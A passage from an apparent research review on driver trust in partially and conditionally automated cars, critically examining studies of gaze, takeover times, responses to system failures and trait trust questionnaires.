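The overall pattern also doesn't show that each layer of trust is independently linked to gaze. Dispositional trust could correlate with checking only because it raises learned trust, and a sample of 35 people is too small to separate the two reliably.

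The researchers suggested that a car might one day infer its driver's trust from gaze, which they considered a more direct measure of trust than other behaviour. The car would often be wrong, because even if trust and checking correlated at −0.50, about a third of the people who checked less than average would have below-average trust. They might check less because they are tired, busy or bored by the road.

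Walker, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*, tried to measure trust better than gaze alone could by also measuring sweating. They recorded electrodermal activity, a change in how well the skin conducts electricity, which rises when a person is tense or excited. People who reported more trust monitored the road less, paid more attention to a task unrelated to driving, and had lower electrodermal activity. Gaze and electrodermal activity together predicted reported trust better than either did alone. This makes sense because a driver may watch the road out of conscientiousness rather than nervousness, and is then unlikely to sweat.

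*Gaze behavior, skin conductance, and trust in automation* (Wang, 2018) seems to describe the same experiment. One group used a simulated car that drove perfectly, and another used one that drove poorly. Everyone rated their trust after each phase of driving, so the ratings measured trust in the car they had just used. Trust was higher in the perfect car, and people with more trust looked at the road less.

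The two groups make the correlation hard to interpret. In an invented example, drivers of the good car rate their trust at 5.5 out of 7 on average and watch the road for an average of 40 per cent of the time, while drivers of the poor car average 4.0 and 60 per cent. Within each group, trust and watching the road are unrelated, with standard deviations of 1 point and 15 percentage points. If the groups are the same size, pooling them still produces a correlation of −0.33.

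In the invented case, people trust the car less and watch it more when it drives badly, as well-calibrated drivers should. This pattern would not show whether some people watch less than others in the same car, which is what matters for a trait questionnaire. Correlations within each group would show that.

### Where trust and gaze come apart

If gaze were a reliable sign of trust, the two should change together when the car's behaviour changes. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles*. They put 13 drivers in a simulator and told them to monitor the car continuously. The car drove normally at first. It then made one aggressive drive, clipping kerbs and overshooting corners, and one hesitant drive, creeping along and braking too early, in random order. After each drive, participants completed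 Jian's scale, which measured their trust in the system they had just used.

Because everyone was supposed to be watching, the researchers examined how the eyes moved. The results did not match the trust ratings very well:

| | Normal | Aggressive | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust compared with normal driving | – | significantly lower | no significant change |
| Fixations longer than 400 ms | 114.9 | 134.4 | 200.6 |
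| Total time in those fixations | 133.8 s | 166.0 s | 229.3 s |
| Large eye movements | 9.7% | 7.2% | 9.2% |

Long fixations changed most with the hesitant car, which people trusted about as much as the normal one. Li and colleagues suggest that the long fixations may reflect reduced trust in how consistently the car made decisions. A simpler explanation is that the hesitant drive probably took longer, because all three drives covered the same route and the hesitant car crept and made long stops. A longer drive leaves more time for fixations of every kind, so fixations per minute would have been a fairer comparison. The average length of a long fixation hardly changed, from 1.16 seconds in the normal drive to 1.14 seconds in the hesitant one.

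The results for the aggressive car support a link somewhat better, since trust fell and large eye movements became rarer. But a car that lurches round corners also draws people's attention, and they might have narrowed their gaze because they expected an impact, whatever they thought of the system in general.

In a 2019 simulator experiment with passengers, the way the car drove changed their trust ratings but not where they looked. Their trust ratings also correlated more weakly with looking at safety-relevant parts of the scene than drivers' ratings had in other recent studies. Passengers have no duty to watch and usually can't step in, so they have less reason to monitor the car when they distrust it.

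Warnings can also hide a link between trust and where drivers look, as the Munich study of Level 2 driving suggests. Drivers who had experienced the system's limits trusted it less than drivers who hadn't, but both groups looked away from the road about 20 per cent of the time. The car warned drivers whenever they looked away too long, which probably kept the two groups' time looking away similar.

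Some recent work measured both trust and gaze but did not show how they are related. In *Trust and Visual Focus in Automated Vehicles* (Singh, Ziat and colleagues, 2025), 20 beginner and experienced drivers completed a 17-minute simulated drive that included manual driving, uneventful automated driving and automated driving with critical events. Both groups trusted the system more by the end, and their glances changed between the conditions, especially in response to critical events. *Behind the autonomous wheel*, a thesis with the same design and findings, adds that beginners and experienced drivers differed in where they directed their attention.

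These are two separate changes, and neither shows that the more trusting drivers looked away more. The researchers also found that beginners' lane position varied more in critical conditions, which they took to suggest overreliance. Inexperience would explain it just as well, since beginners are less practised at keeping a car steady.

### Looking at the machine

In most of these experiments, monitoring means looking at the road. People can also monitor the machine directly by reading its displays, and the results on display reading seem at first to conflict.

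Cai, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Shifts in Driver Attention and Trust Across Manual and Autonomous Driving*, studied 34 people in simulated Level 3 driving. Those with more trust looked at the in-vehicle displays more often and for longer, and looked at the tablet sooner. The pattern was clearest while the car drove itself and during handovers. The researchers concluded that very high trust may reduce attention to the displays that matter for monitoring.

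The information on the tablet makes this conclusion less secure. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, describe a simulator study with the same number of people and a matching set-up. Its tablet displayed the speed limit, the type of road, coming events such as roadworks, and how well the car perceived its surroundings. People had no second task and had to stay focused on driving and respond to takeover requests, even though the car was at Level 3.

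A driver who reads on the tablet that the car's perception has dropped to "poor" is monitoring the car well. Yet in their hypotheses, the researchers grouped looking at the tablet with secondary tasks. If the 2025 participants saw the same screen, the trusting ones may have been neglecting the road or supervising the car through the information on the screen. Trust in the displays could also explain the result, because people have more reason to consult a screen they believe. Researchers could test these explanations by making the tablet report a problem and recording who noticed.

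Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, found the opposite pattern outside driving. They pooled three experiments in which people worked alongside automation that handled a system-monitoring task. People who trusted the automation more looked at that task less. Looking at the task display let them check for mistakes the automation might make, whereas drivers check mostly by looking at the road.

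Sato and colleagues also distinguished three grounds for trust that Lee and See had described. Performance is how well and how reliably the automation works, process is whether it works in a way that suits the job, and purpose is whether its designers built it to do what the person wants. Only trust based on performance was associated with less looking.

This is plausible, because people check a machine to catch its mistakes, so their beliefs about how often it makes them should directly affect their checking. A person can think that the designers of a lane-keeping system meant well and still expect the car to drift. However, Sato and colleagues would need to compare the correlations with each other to show that the three links differ.

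If the difference is real, the competence statements in the PTT-A might predict checking somewhat better than its total score does. The gain would probably be small because the facets overlap so much.

### Can a score taken before the drive predict gaze?

Zhang, Ma and colleagues came closest to testing whether general trust predicts how people supervise a car. In early 2018 they recruited drivers aged 20 to 35 who had never used an automated vehicle, and analysed data from 48 of them. Before driving, each person rated 21 statements about automation, such as "Automation improves my performance". Because the drivers had no experience with automated cars, their scores are closer to a measure of disposition than the ratings in most other gaze studies, although what they had heard about such cars may have affected their answers.

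The researchers split the drivers at the average score into high-trust and low-trust groups of 24 each. For half an hour, the simulated car steered and kept its speed on a monotonous motorway, while a tablet on the steering wheel played either a variety show or the news. Pictures of pedestrians appeared at the sides of the screen every 20 to 100 seconds. Drivers had to brake as soon as they saw one, so they had to watch the road, as at Level 2.

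The high-trust group spent more time looking at the video (*p* = 0.022). Trust accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation that remained after allowing for the type of video. The evidence that the high-trust group looked ahead less was weaker. In the first ten minutes, they looked ahead for an average of about 253 seconds and the low-trust group for about 348, assuming the article's figures are in seconds. Zhang and colleagues call this difference significant, but its *p* value was 0.060. Over the full half hour, the evidence was weaker still (*p* = 0.117).

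The type of video had a clearer effect on looking ahead than trust did (*p* = 0.008). Carmakers might reduce inattention more by controlling what the screen shows than by identifying which drivers trust machines.

The high-trust drivers were also slower to brake and missed more pedestrians. A miss meant no response within 2.1 seconds. Drivers who looked ahead for longer missed fewer pedestrians. Gender alone explained 9.6 per cent of the variation in accuracy, and adding the time spent looking ahead raised this to 29.7 per cent. The time spent looking to the sides, where the pedestrians appeared, did not predict accuracy. Perhaps drivers noticed the pedestrians in their peripheral vision while looking ahead.

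By the last ten minutes, the two groups no longer differed noticeably in accuracy. This fits the tally model, in which general trust matters most at first. The groups' trust scores had also moved closer together by the end, but part of that convergence is a statistical effect. Some people land in a high-scoring group because they happened to give higher ratings than usual that day, and their second score tends to fall back towards the average even if their trust hasn't changed.

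The low-trust drivers reported more mental effort, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that they were more nervous and scanned the road more. As support, they cite a difference in pupil size in the first ten minutes, since pupils widen under mental load. But the reported test statistic is *F* = 0.536, far too small to be significant. The effort ratings are better evidence, although the drivers gave them only after the drive, when they already knew how hard they had worked to spot the pedestrians.

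Dividing drivers at the average score also throws away information. With a cut-off of 3.331, a driver who scores 3.32 falls in the low-trust group and one who scores 3.34 falls in the high-trust group, although their answers are almost the same. Correlating the original scores with gaze would have used all the data and made the result easier to compare with other studies.

Few other researchers have tested trait questionnaires against drivers' eye movements. Tang and colleagues compared gaze with ratings on Jian's scale, which is not a trait questionnaire. The Munich researchers gave Körber's propensity items to a total of 45 drivers, then recorded their gaze over five drives. They used the scores to describe their samples and did not report whether the scores predicted where people looked. Anyone with those data could test this without a new experiment.

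Eye-tracking tests of the CPRS and the AICP-R in drivers are even scarcer, although the AICP-R's developers called for them. In a good study, drivers would complete the Monitoring scale some weeks in advance, then use a Level 2 car with a phone they were free to pick up, while researchers measured how long each look away from the road lasted. The researchers should also ask drivers how much they trust that car, to test whether the scale predicts anything that trust does not.

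## Trust ratings and responses to system failures

A driver who looks away from the road comes to harm only if something goes wrong and she reacts late or not at all. Researchers study these reactions by making a simulated car fail or putting an obstacle in front of a real one. Their experiments show that what drivers hear about a particular car beforehand can delay their response by more than a second. There is much less evidence that general trust has this effect, because most of these researchers measured or manipulated trust in the particular car being driven.

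### Requests, silent failures and unhandled hazards

Suppose Ruth's car reaches roadworks. It might sound a chime and ask her to take over (a takeover request), or follow an old lane marking into the next lane without warning (a silent failure). Or its steering and braking might work as designed, but its sensors cannot recognise a pallet lying in the lane (an unhandled hazard).

Ruth can respond to a request even if she was watching a film when the chime sounded. To catch a silent failure, she has to see or feel the car going the wrong way. She must both see the pallet and realise that the car will not brake for it. If she trusts the car too much, she can hit the pallet even though she has seen it.

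Trust may also speed drivers' responses to some events and slow their responses to others. Li (2025), in *Effect of Reliability Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, describes a distinction from aviation research between compliance, which is how an operator responds to an alert, and reliance, which here means how the operator responds when there is no alert. A driver who believes the car's warnings should react quickly to a request to take over. If the same driver also takes silence to mean that all is well, they should be slow to catch a failure that triggers no warning. Averaging reaction times over both events could therefore hide the effect of trust on each. Li adds that some driver behavior in automated cars does not fit this division neatly.

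In *Under pressure*, Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) staged a silent and an obvious failure for the same 38 people, who were doing another task in a simulator with conditional automation. The silent failure removed the turn signals from the car's displays, and the obvious one was a ransomware attack on the car. Drivers took over and stopped their other task more often after the ransomware attack. This difference need not reflect trust, because many drivers may not have noticed the missing turn signals or may have seen no reason to take over because of them. After both failures, the drivers who took over steered less steadily than the automation had but held a more even speed.

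A timely warning can greatly improve how drivers respond to a hazard. In Swedish test-track experiments, drivers who received a takeover request before a hazard appeared generally handled it about as well as people who had been driving by hand. Several of them were looking mainly away from the road just before and after the request.

The level of automation determines which failures a driver should have to catch. Under partial automation, the driver is responsible for catching silent failures and hazards the car does not handle. Under conditional automation (Level 3), the car should deal with most of these itself or ask the driver to take over, so a silent failure tests how people cope when the car does not work as promised.

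### Takeover time, time to collision and missed responses

Takeover time is the time from the takeover request, or the start of the failure, to the driver's first action. *Conduite complètement automatisée* (Payre, 2015), a French doctoral thesis on learning to take back control, defines that action as the first movement of the steering wheel, accelerator or brake. A light touch was enough, so a short takeover time does not prove that the driver had understood the situation.

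A long takeover time is not always bad. Payre's drivers took 8.7 seconds on average when the car announced that its automated zone was ending, because they had time to spare, but only 4.3 seconds when the system broke down. Takeover times are therefore comparable only between drivers who had the same amount of time available.

Time to collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. Researchers often report the lowest value a driver reaches as a measure of how close the event came to a crash. A delay in braking that looks small in a table of averages can decide whether there is a crash. In an invented example, two cars travel at 108 km/h (30 metres per second) towards a stationary obstacle. One driver brakes hard, at 8 m/s², when the obstacle is 80 metres away and the time to collision is 2.7 seconds, and stops 24 metres short of it. The other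 brakes just as hard but 1.15 seconds later, about 45 metres from the obstacle, and hits it at roughly 47 km/h.

Drivers who never respond to a system failure have no takeover time, so the average leaves them out. If eight of ten trusting drivers brake after two seconds and the other two hit the obstacle, the average is two seconds and the group looks quick. Researchers therefore need to report missed responses and collisions separately.

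Researchers also have to count needless interventions, because a driver who brakes at every shadow will catch every failure. Signal detection theory combines the two in a measure called *d′*:

*d′* = *z*(share of failures caught) − *z*(share of harmless events that prompted braking).

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A driver who catches 80 per cent of failures and brakes at 20 per cent of harmless events has a *d′* of 1.68. A driver who catches 95 per cent of failures but brakes at 60 per cent of harmless events has a lower *d′*, 1.39, because much of her success comes from braking so readily.

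### Changing trust before the drive

The clearest evidence that trust in a car affects how drivers respond comes from a 2018 simulator experiment with 40 drivers at the Technical University of Munich. Before the drive, one group received information designed to raise their trust in a car with conditional automation, and the other received information designed to lower it. The difference in reported trust between the groups was medium-sized.

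Everyone then drove for 17 minutes on a motorway and faced three situations, with another task to do between them. Taking over was optional in the first and third, but in the second the car would hit an obstacle unless the driver took over. The trust-promoted group took over 1,154 milliseconds later on average, and their lowest time to collision was 933 milliseconds shorter. Six of them hit the obstacle, and nobody in the other group did. If each group had 20 drivers, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time.

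The trust-promoted group had also looked less at the road and instruments and more at the other task. That may explain much of the delay, because a driver who is reading, as Level 3 allowed, has to look up and work out what is happening before she can act.

This result concerns induced trust. The researchers decided who received which information, so people with a strong general tendency to trust machines could end up in either group. In Ruth's case, that information corresponds to what her colleague and the manual tell her before her first drive. The experiment shows that a carmaker's introduction can contribute to crashes, but not that a trait questionnaire would have identified the six drivers who crashed.

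The experiment does not quite prove that trust itself caused the delay. Information that makes people trust a car may also change what they think it can do, or suggest that the researchers expect them not to intervene. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test whether, within the same group, drivers who reported more trust took over later.

One reported result contradicts the others. The trust-promoted group supposedly had 3.65 and 5 times the odds of overruling the car in the optional situations. Odds are the share of people who do something divided by the share who do not, so if 20 per cent of the trust-lowered group had taken over, odds five times as high would mean about 56 per cent in the trust-promoted group. People who have just learned to trust a car should overrule it less often, so the researchers may have reversed the groups when they described this result.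 Or perhaps drivers who had been watching could see that the situation was harmless, while those absorbed in the other task looked up in alarm and took over. The delay and the collisions are much better evidence about trust than these optional takeovers.

### Trust after a failure

Trust can also change within a single drive, and drivers' behaviour may change with it. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, tracked both in 40 people with little or no experience of automated driving. The participants used a simulator with conditional automation and could watch YouTube videos on a tablet. The researchers told them they remained responsible for safety but did not describe the system's limitations. Each drive lasted about 15 minutes, and participants rated their trust aloud eight times on a scale from 1 to 7.

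The first drive was sunny and the car drove well. In the second, there was heavy rain and poor visibility, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and the researchers said that half of each person's payment depended on how well they drove. (Everyone received the full amount in the end.)

| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
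| Manual takeovers per person | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

Ebinger and colleagues conclude that drivers respond appropriately to risk. The drivers' behaviour does look sensible, but the car also performed worse in the high-risk drive, swerving four times. Drivers took over about three times, so the swerves alone could have lowered trust and prompted most of the takeovers. A sunny drive with swerves and a rainy drive without them would have separated the effect of the car from the effect of the weather.

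In the third drive, the car twice swerved strongly into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds without a takeover request. Half the drivers experienced these failures early in the drive and the other half late. Among those with early failures, trust fell immediately after the first swerve, was rising again ten seconds after the second ended, and later recovered fully. Drivers also looked at the road more during the failures but then returned to the video, and by the end they monitored the road no more than at the start. Kraus et al. had found a similar fall and recovery in trust after a malfunction.

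Ebinger and colleagues see the slow return of trust as a drawback, because drivers miss the automation's benefits in the meantime, and they suggest helping drivers to readjust. But full recovery within the same drive seems more worrying than slow recovery. The car had changed lanes by itself twice within a few minutes, and nobody had told the drivers why or said that the fault was gone. A well-calibrated driver would probably end such a trip trusting the car less than she did at the start. If Ruth's car did this on Monday and she was watching videos again by the end of the trip, she would be poorly prepared for another unexpected lane change on Tuesday.

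The timing of the failures made no significant difference. Trust dropped by an average of 31 per cent after an early failure and 35 per cent after a late one. But with only 20 people in each group, the results are compatible with late failures reducing trust by anywhere from about 12 percentage points less to 19 points more than early ones. Drivers in both groups had also experienced the slight swerves in the previous drive, so even the early failure may not have completely surprised them.

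These group averages show that people trust a car less, watch it more and take over more often when it drives badly. Ebinger and colleagues reported no trait measure and did not test whether the more trusting drivers took over least.

### Slower recovery among trusting drivers

Payre's thesis comes closer to answering that question because he compared drivers with each other. He had 69 people drive a simulated car that steered, braked and overtook by itself on a motorway at 130 km/h. He called this fully automated driving, but the drivers had to stay at the wheel and were responsible for the car.

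Before the main drive, all drivers practised for three minutes. In the simple version, they switched the automation on and took over once at the end. In the elaborate version, they also experienced overtaking and practised another takeover. After two uneventful minutes in the main drive, an alarm sounded and a message announced a system breakdown. The car stopped steering and gradually slowed, and nobody explicitly told the drivers to take over.

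In *Fully automated driving*, Payre, Cestac and Delhomme (2016) reported that after simple practice, people who trusted the system more took longer to respond when it broke down. They found no such correlation after elaborate practice, and concluded that suitable practice may reduce the harm done by overtrust.

As with the personality studies, that conclusion requires directly comparing the two correlations. Only 60 drivers had usable data for the breakdown, about 30 in each group. With groups that small, even correlations of 0.40 and 0.10 would not differ significantly.

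The drivers also rated their trust after the drive, when they had already experienced the breakdown, so these ratings measured learned trust. The car slowed down gently, so a driver who reacted late and came to no harm may have decided that the system was forgiving and trusted it more. In that case, the slow response would have caused the higher trust rather than resulted from it. One of the six trust statements was about the driver's confidence in her own ability to take back control, rather than her trust in the system.

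Payre also staged an event in which drivers did not need to act. While the car was overtaking, another vehicle pulled out in front, and the car braked in time by itself. Six of the 69 drivers took over. Trust correlated with taking over at −0.15, which was not significant. This is weak evidence against a link, because a correlation with a yes-or-no outcome shrinks when almost everyone does the same thing. If drivers' underlying readiness to intervene is normally distributed and only the most ready 9 per cent take over, a correlation of −0.15 between trust and taking over would correspond to about −0.27 between trust and readiness.

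*Impact of training and in-vehicle task performance on manual control recovery* describes a follow-up with 113 drivers. Some practised only briefly, while others read an explanation of the system, watched a demonstration and practised more. According to Payre's thesis, the second group responded faster in an emergency and used the pedals more accurately. Their training also reduced overtrust. Doing another task slowed drivers' responses but did not significantly affect how accurately they used the pedals. The training changed both trust and skill, so it is unclear which change made drivers faster. This hardly matters to a carmaker, because the training helped without anyone first identifying the trusting drivers.

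### Watching the hazard without acting

Britten, Johns and colleagues (2023), in *Do you trust me?*, cite two studies of partial automation in which some drivers hit an object even though they were looking at the road with their hands on the wheel. They also cite one of these studies, by Victor and colleagues (2018), as evidence that drivers who trust automation more are more likely to do nothing.

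These drivers would have looked like good supervisors in eye-tracking data. They also were not complacent under Parasuraman and Manzey's three conditions, because they were checking the road, even though this did not help. They seem to have relied too much on the car, expecting it to deal with the object, while still monitoring the road adequately. The Monitoring scale of the AICP-R might therefore miss such drivers, because its items are about whether automation needs watching. A questionnaire on how often people expect automation to make mistakes seems better suited to finding them, although this would need testing.

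Britten and colleagues studied the opposite situation, in which the car handled the hazard properly and the driver could only interfere. Their 36 participants, aged 30 to 75, spent about two hours on public roads in a Ford that switched between manual driving, partial automation and conditional automation. An experimenter in the back seat simulated part of the automation by steering with a second set of controls, a method called Wizard of Oz.

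On a test track afterwards, the Ford followed another vehicle at about 72 km/h with conditional automation switched on. One of the two vehicles then braked and the other swerved, revealing a cardboard box in the lane. The Ford avoided the box without help. Of the 34 people with usable video, 11 reached for the steering wheel and only two intervened, both safely. Just before the manoeuvre, 22 people had been looking ahead, including both who intervened, and the other 12 had been looking elsewhere.

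Britten and colleagues conclude that most participants trusted the system enough not to intervene. However, they gave no trust questionnaire, and people may leave the controls alone for other reasons. The manoeuvre was moderate and over within ten seconds, so some drivers may have been too surprised to act. Participants also knew that the experimenter behind them could take control, and may have trusted the experimenter. Even with trust scores, two interventions would have been too few to reveal a relationship between trust and intervention.

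A 2022 simulator study by Becker and colleagues, as Britten and colleagues summarise it, did measure trust. When a vehicle cut in and the car had to brake hard, drivers took over in 16 to 26 per cent of cases, and those with less trust were more likely to do so. Some of these takeovers led to collisions that the car would have avoided. Low trust can therefore be dangerous too, and whether a quick intervention is good depends on what the car was about to do. A carmaker that used a questionnaire only to find drivers who trust too much would miss those who take over while the car is handling a situation successfully.

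### Unchanged ratings, changed behaviour

Trust ratings sometimes stay the same while drivers' responses change. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* describes an experiment in which an assistant in a car with conditional automation gave drivers information about takeover requests. The information was always accurate for some drivers and accurate 67 per cent of the time for others. When drivers had to ask for the information, they complied with fewer requests if the assistant was unreliable. When the assistant explained both what was happening and why without being asked, its reliability made no difference to compliance. Reliability also strongly affected how long takeovers took, but the drivers' trust ratings did not change.

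The researchers call compliance "behavioral trust". The term implies that compliance comes from trust, but the unchanged ratings give some reason to doubt this. Drivers may have learned that the assistant was often wrong and acted on that knowledge without revising their general opinion of the car. The questionnaire may also have been too coarse to detect a small change in trust.

Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025) also found that ratings and behaviour did not match. In their simulator study, drivers gradually lost trust as they approached and passed the point of a projected collision. Petkac and colleagues conclude that questionnaires may overlook parts of trust that show up in behaviour. But behaviour also reflects fear, habit and the demands of the moment, so a mismatch does not prove that the questionnaire is the faulty measure.

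### Do trait scores predict the response?

Tang and colleagues cite an earlier study that found no significant link between drivers' general propensity to trust and how quickly they took over. Such a null result is informative only if the sample was large enough. If the true correlation were 0.30, researchers would need about 85 drivers for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, and for a correlation of 0.20 they would need almost 200. Most experiments with staged failures have between 30 and 70 drivers.

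In Tang's own experiment with 30 young men, the car failed to handle a hazard in 5 of the 20 trials in each automated condition. The other 15 were harmless, though some included a false warning. The men distinguished hazardous from harmless trials better with partial than with full automation (a *d′* of 0.81 against 0.28). They took an average of 2.6 seconds to brake when driving by hand and 3.5 seconds with partial automation. Men who trusted the automation more before the drive tended to have a smaller increase in braking time, but the correlation (−0.27) was not significant.

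The claim of "social complacency" is based on the correlation between this slowdown and trust in people, but the slowdown correlated more strongly with psychoticism (0.46). Psychoticism is a personality trait that has more to do with tough-mindedness and impulsiveness than with mental illness. Tang and colleagues do not build a theory on that result, though they have about as much reason to as they do with trust in people. They compared six questionnaire scores with six measures of how the men's responses changed. Four of the 36 correlations were significant, and about two would be expected by chance.

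In Zhang's video experiment, drivers with high general trust braked later for pedestrians, which is somewhat better evidence of a link between trust and responses to failures. However, the automation did not fail, and pedestrians appeared so often that all the drivers expected them. A real failure may happen once in several months, so a driver who does well at a repeated braking task may still be unprepared for it.

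The best-known tests of whether complacency potential predicts missed failures are small laboratory studies of the CPRS, in which people did simulated flight tasks. They cannot show how a driver would respond to a car that drifts out of its lane. The AICP-R's Monitoring scale is more promising for silent failures, because drivers have to be watching the car to catch them.

An eye-tracking study of the PTT-A and the Monitoring scale could also test responses to failure if it had at least 85 drivers and ended with a surprise failure. Each driver should face only one failure, because everyone is on guard after the first. The researchers should also include manoeuvres that the car handles correctly, to test whether low scorers intervene when they should not.

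## Trust and overreliance on public roads

On her commute, Ruth decides when to switch the automation on, whether to pick up her phone and how long to look at it. No experimenter stages a failure, and most of her lapses have no consequences. Studies on public roads can therefore show how people supervise Level 2 cars when they set their own priorities. These studies have recorded a lot of inattention, but few included a trait questionnaire, and most of the evidence on trust comes from people rating the cars they already drive.

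### What counts as overreliance

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents. Its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) defines overreliance as using an automated system without monitoring it properly, or in situations that do not suit its design. For example, a driver might text or take long glances at a screen while partial automation is on, or leave it on through roadworks that it cannot handle.

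Taking both hands off the wheel is harder to classify, because it can be misuse in one car and intended use in another. Carsten, Perrier and Jamson (2023), in *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use*, describe the UN steering rules that then applied in Britain. A car with assisted steering had to show a warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel, sound one after 30 seconds, and switch the assistance off after 60. In North America, some manufacturers sell Level 2 systems that let drivers take their hands off as long as they watch the road.

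Drivers who text while the car steers may also text when they steer themselves, so doing a second task isn't always a sign of overreliance. To show that automation makes drivers less attentive, researchers have to compare automated with manual driving, and their results depend heavily on which manual driving they choose.

### Cameras in borrowed cars

In a typical field trial, researchers lend people cars with cameras that film the driver and equipment that logs when the automation is on. Coders can then note from the video where drivers look, what they hold and whether they touch the wheel. For example, Stapel, Happee and colleagues gave cars equipped this way to drivers who had never used automation (*Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions*).

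Most trials of this kind have found that drivers pay less attention to the road under Level 2. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (2022) summarises two of them. In a Virginia study, drivers spent less time looking at driving-related tasks when the car controlled its steering and speed. In the other, by Gaspar and Carney, drivers took longer single glances away from the road. Carsten and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their review and found that hands-free systems made the problem worse. But they doubted that the hands-free results would apply fully to British drivers, who are generally less inclined than North Americans to do other things at the wheel.

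Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, followed three groups totalling 29 people for four weeks as they drove cars with Volvo's Pilot Assist. In the last two weeks, drivers were more likely to be distracted by something they were looking at and handling, or to have both hands off the wheel, when Pilot Assist was on than when they drove manually. Such behaviour had become more common since the first two weeks in two of the groups, while the third did it often from the start.

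Reagan and colleagues suggest that the nine drivers in the third group, who might seem complacent by nature, may instead have spent more time on roads where the system works well. They compared driving modes and periods rather than more and less trusting drivers, so they could not tell whether disposition also contributed.

### Two comparisons, two answers

A trial at the University of Utah shows why the choice of manual driving matters. In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) lent Level 2 cars to about 30 people who had never used such systems and filmed them commuting for six to eight weeks. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, by Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, reports that the researchers advised drivers to use the automation on the interstate whenever they saw fit. On other days, the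 drivers had to drive manually throughout.

Compared with those manual days, drivers using automation listened to the radio more but did not do significantly more of anything else. The researchers also compared automated driving with the stretches that people chose to drive manually on days when automation was available. In that comparison, drivers using automation texted more and did more second tasks in total as well.

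Both results make sense if people switch the automation off when driving becomes difficult and put their phones away at the same time. The stretches they drive manually are then harder than the rest, so comparing them with automated driving exaggerates the effect of the automation. Many naturalistic studies make only this kind of comparison.

The Utah drivers became less careful as the weeks went by. The car warned them more often and they texted more, but texting increased similarly in manual and automated driving. Strayer and colleagues therefore saw no strong signs of overreliance. Their participants had received more training than ordinary buyers get and knew that cameras were filming them, so owners might be less careful.

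### Did a trait score add anything?

The researchers in the Utah trial measured general trust before anyone drove. Participants completed a seven-item scale of propensity to trust technology which, like Merritt's scale, measures whether people trust by default until they have reason to doubt. They also rated their trust in automated driving systems and how useful they thought the systems were. They had never used one, so these ratings reflect both their disposition and what they had heard.

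At the end of the trial, the drivers rated statements about their attention and their future use of automation. The table shows how those ratings correlated with their earlier answers. Asterisks mark statistically significant correlations.

| Statement rated after the trial | General trust in technology | Trust in automated driving | Expected usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| My mind tended to wander | −0.25 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
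| I was able to do more unrelated activities | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| I was comfortable giving up control | −0.27 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| I would be uncomfortable using it without close monitoring | −0.40* | −0.03 | −0.49* |

People who generally trusted technology were less uneasy about not monitoring the car, as one would expect. But if anything, they reported less mind wandering and less comfort in giving up control, when one would expect more of both. Of the 16 correlations between general trust and the ratings, only the one with unease was significant, and chance alone would produce about one. Expected usefulness correlated more consistently with the ratings, although only one of its correlations in the table was significant.

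This is weak evidence that general trust has no effect. With about 30 drivers, a correlation of −0.08 is compatible with a true value between roughly −0.4 and 0.3. The statement about unrelated activities also concerns what drivers felt able to do, which may differ from what they did.

The larger limitation is that these correlations compare one set of ratings with another. Strayer and colleagues had trait scores and video of the same drivers, but they report only how the trait scores relate to the drivers' later answers. Comparing the scores with the coded video would test more directly whether general trust predicts inattention on public roads, though with so few drivers it could detect only a fairly strong relationship.

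### The survey of Level 2 users

Surveys reach many more drivers. For *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers* (2023), Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues analysed answers from 628 people, about four in five of them men, who used partial automation at least monthly in a car no more than four years old. They recruited respondents in the winter of 2020–21 with QR codes at Tesla charging stations in the Netherlands, posts in owners' forums and on social media, and messages to Toyota's European staff.

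Respondents rated three statements about trust, such as trusting the car to stay in its lane, and three about perceived safety, such as feeling relaxed. Two other statements were about engaging in other activities while driving the car, and about using the car because it frees time for such activities. Average agreement with these two was low, at about 2.2 on a five-point scale.

The researchers then fitted a structural equation model, which estimates several relationships at once while allowing for measurement error. Among people with equal perceived safety, those one standard deviation higher in trust scored about 0.31 standard deviations higher on second tasks. The corresponding figure for perceived safety was −0.015, practically zero. The model explained 9 per cent of the variation in second-task scores.

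People who felt safer in their cars were slightly more likely to report doing second tasks. The correlation was small but significant (0.12, against 0.18 for trust). Perceived safety also correlated with trust at 0.48, and it added nothing to the model's prediction of second tasks once trust was included.

The result for trust is also uncertain. Nordhoff and colleagues fitted a second model that added personality, driving history and how well the car performed. Their table gives two values for the effect of trust on secondary tasks, 0.309 and −0.044. The second model explained only 1.3 per cent of the variation in secondary tasks, which is compatible only with the lower value. The 0.309 was probably left over from the first model, and the link with trust seems to have vanished in the second. However, the second model fitted the data poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.83, so it is not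 a sound basis for dismissing the link.

Personality had a small effect. More neurotic people trusted their cars somewhat less (−0.18) and felt clearly less safe in them (−0.41), while extraversion made no difference. Trust depended more on how well respondents thought the car detected lane markings (0.38) and how smoothly it changed speed (0.33). These figures also come from the poorly fitting model.

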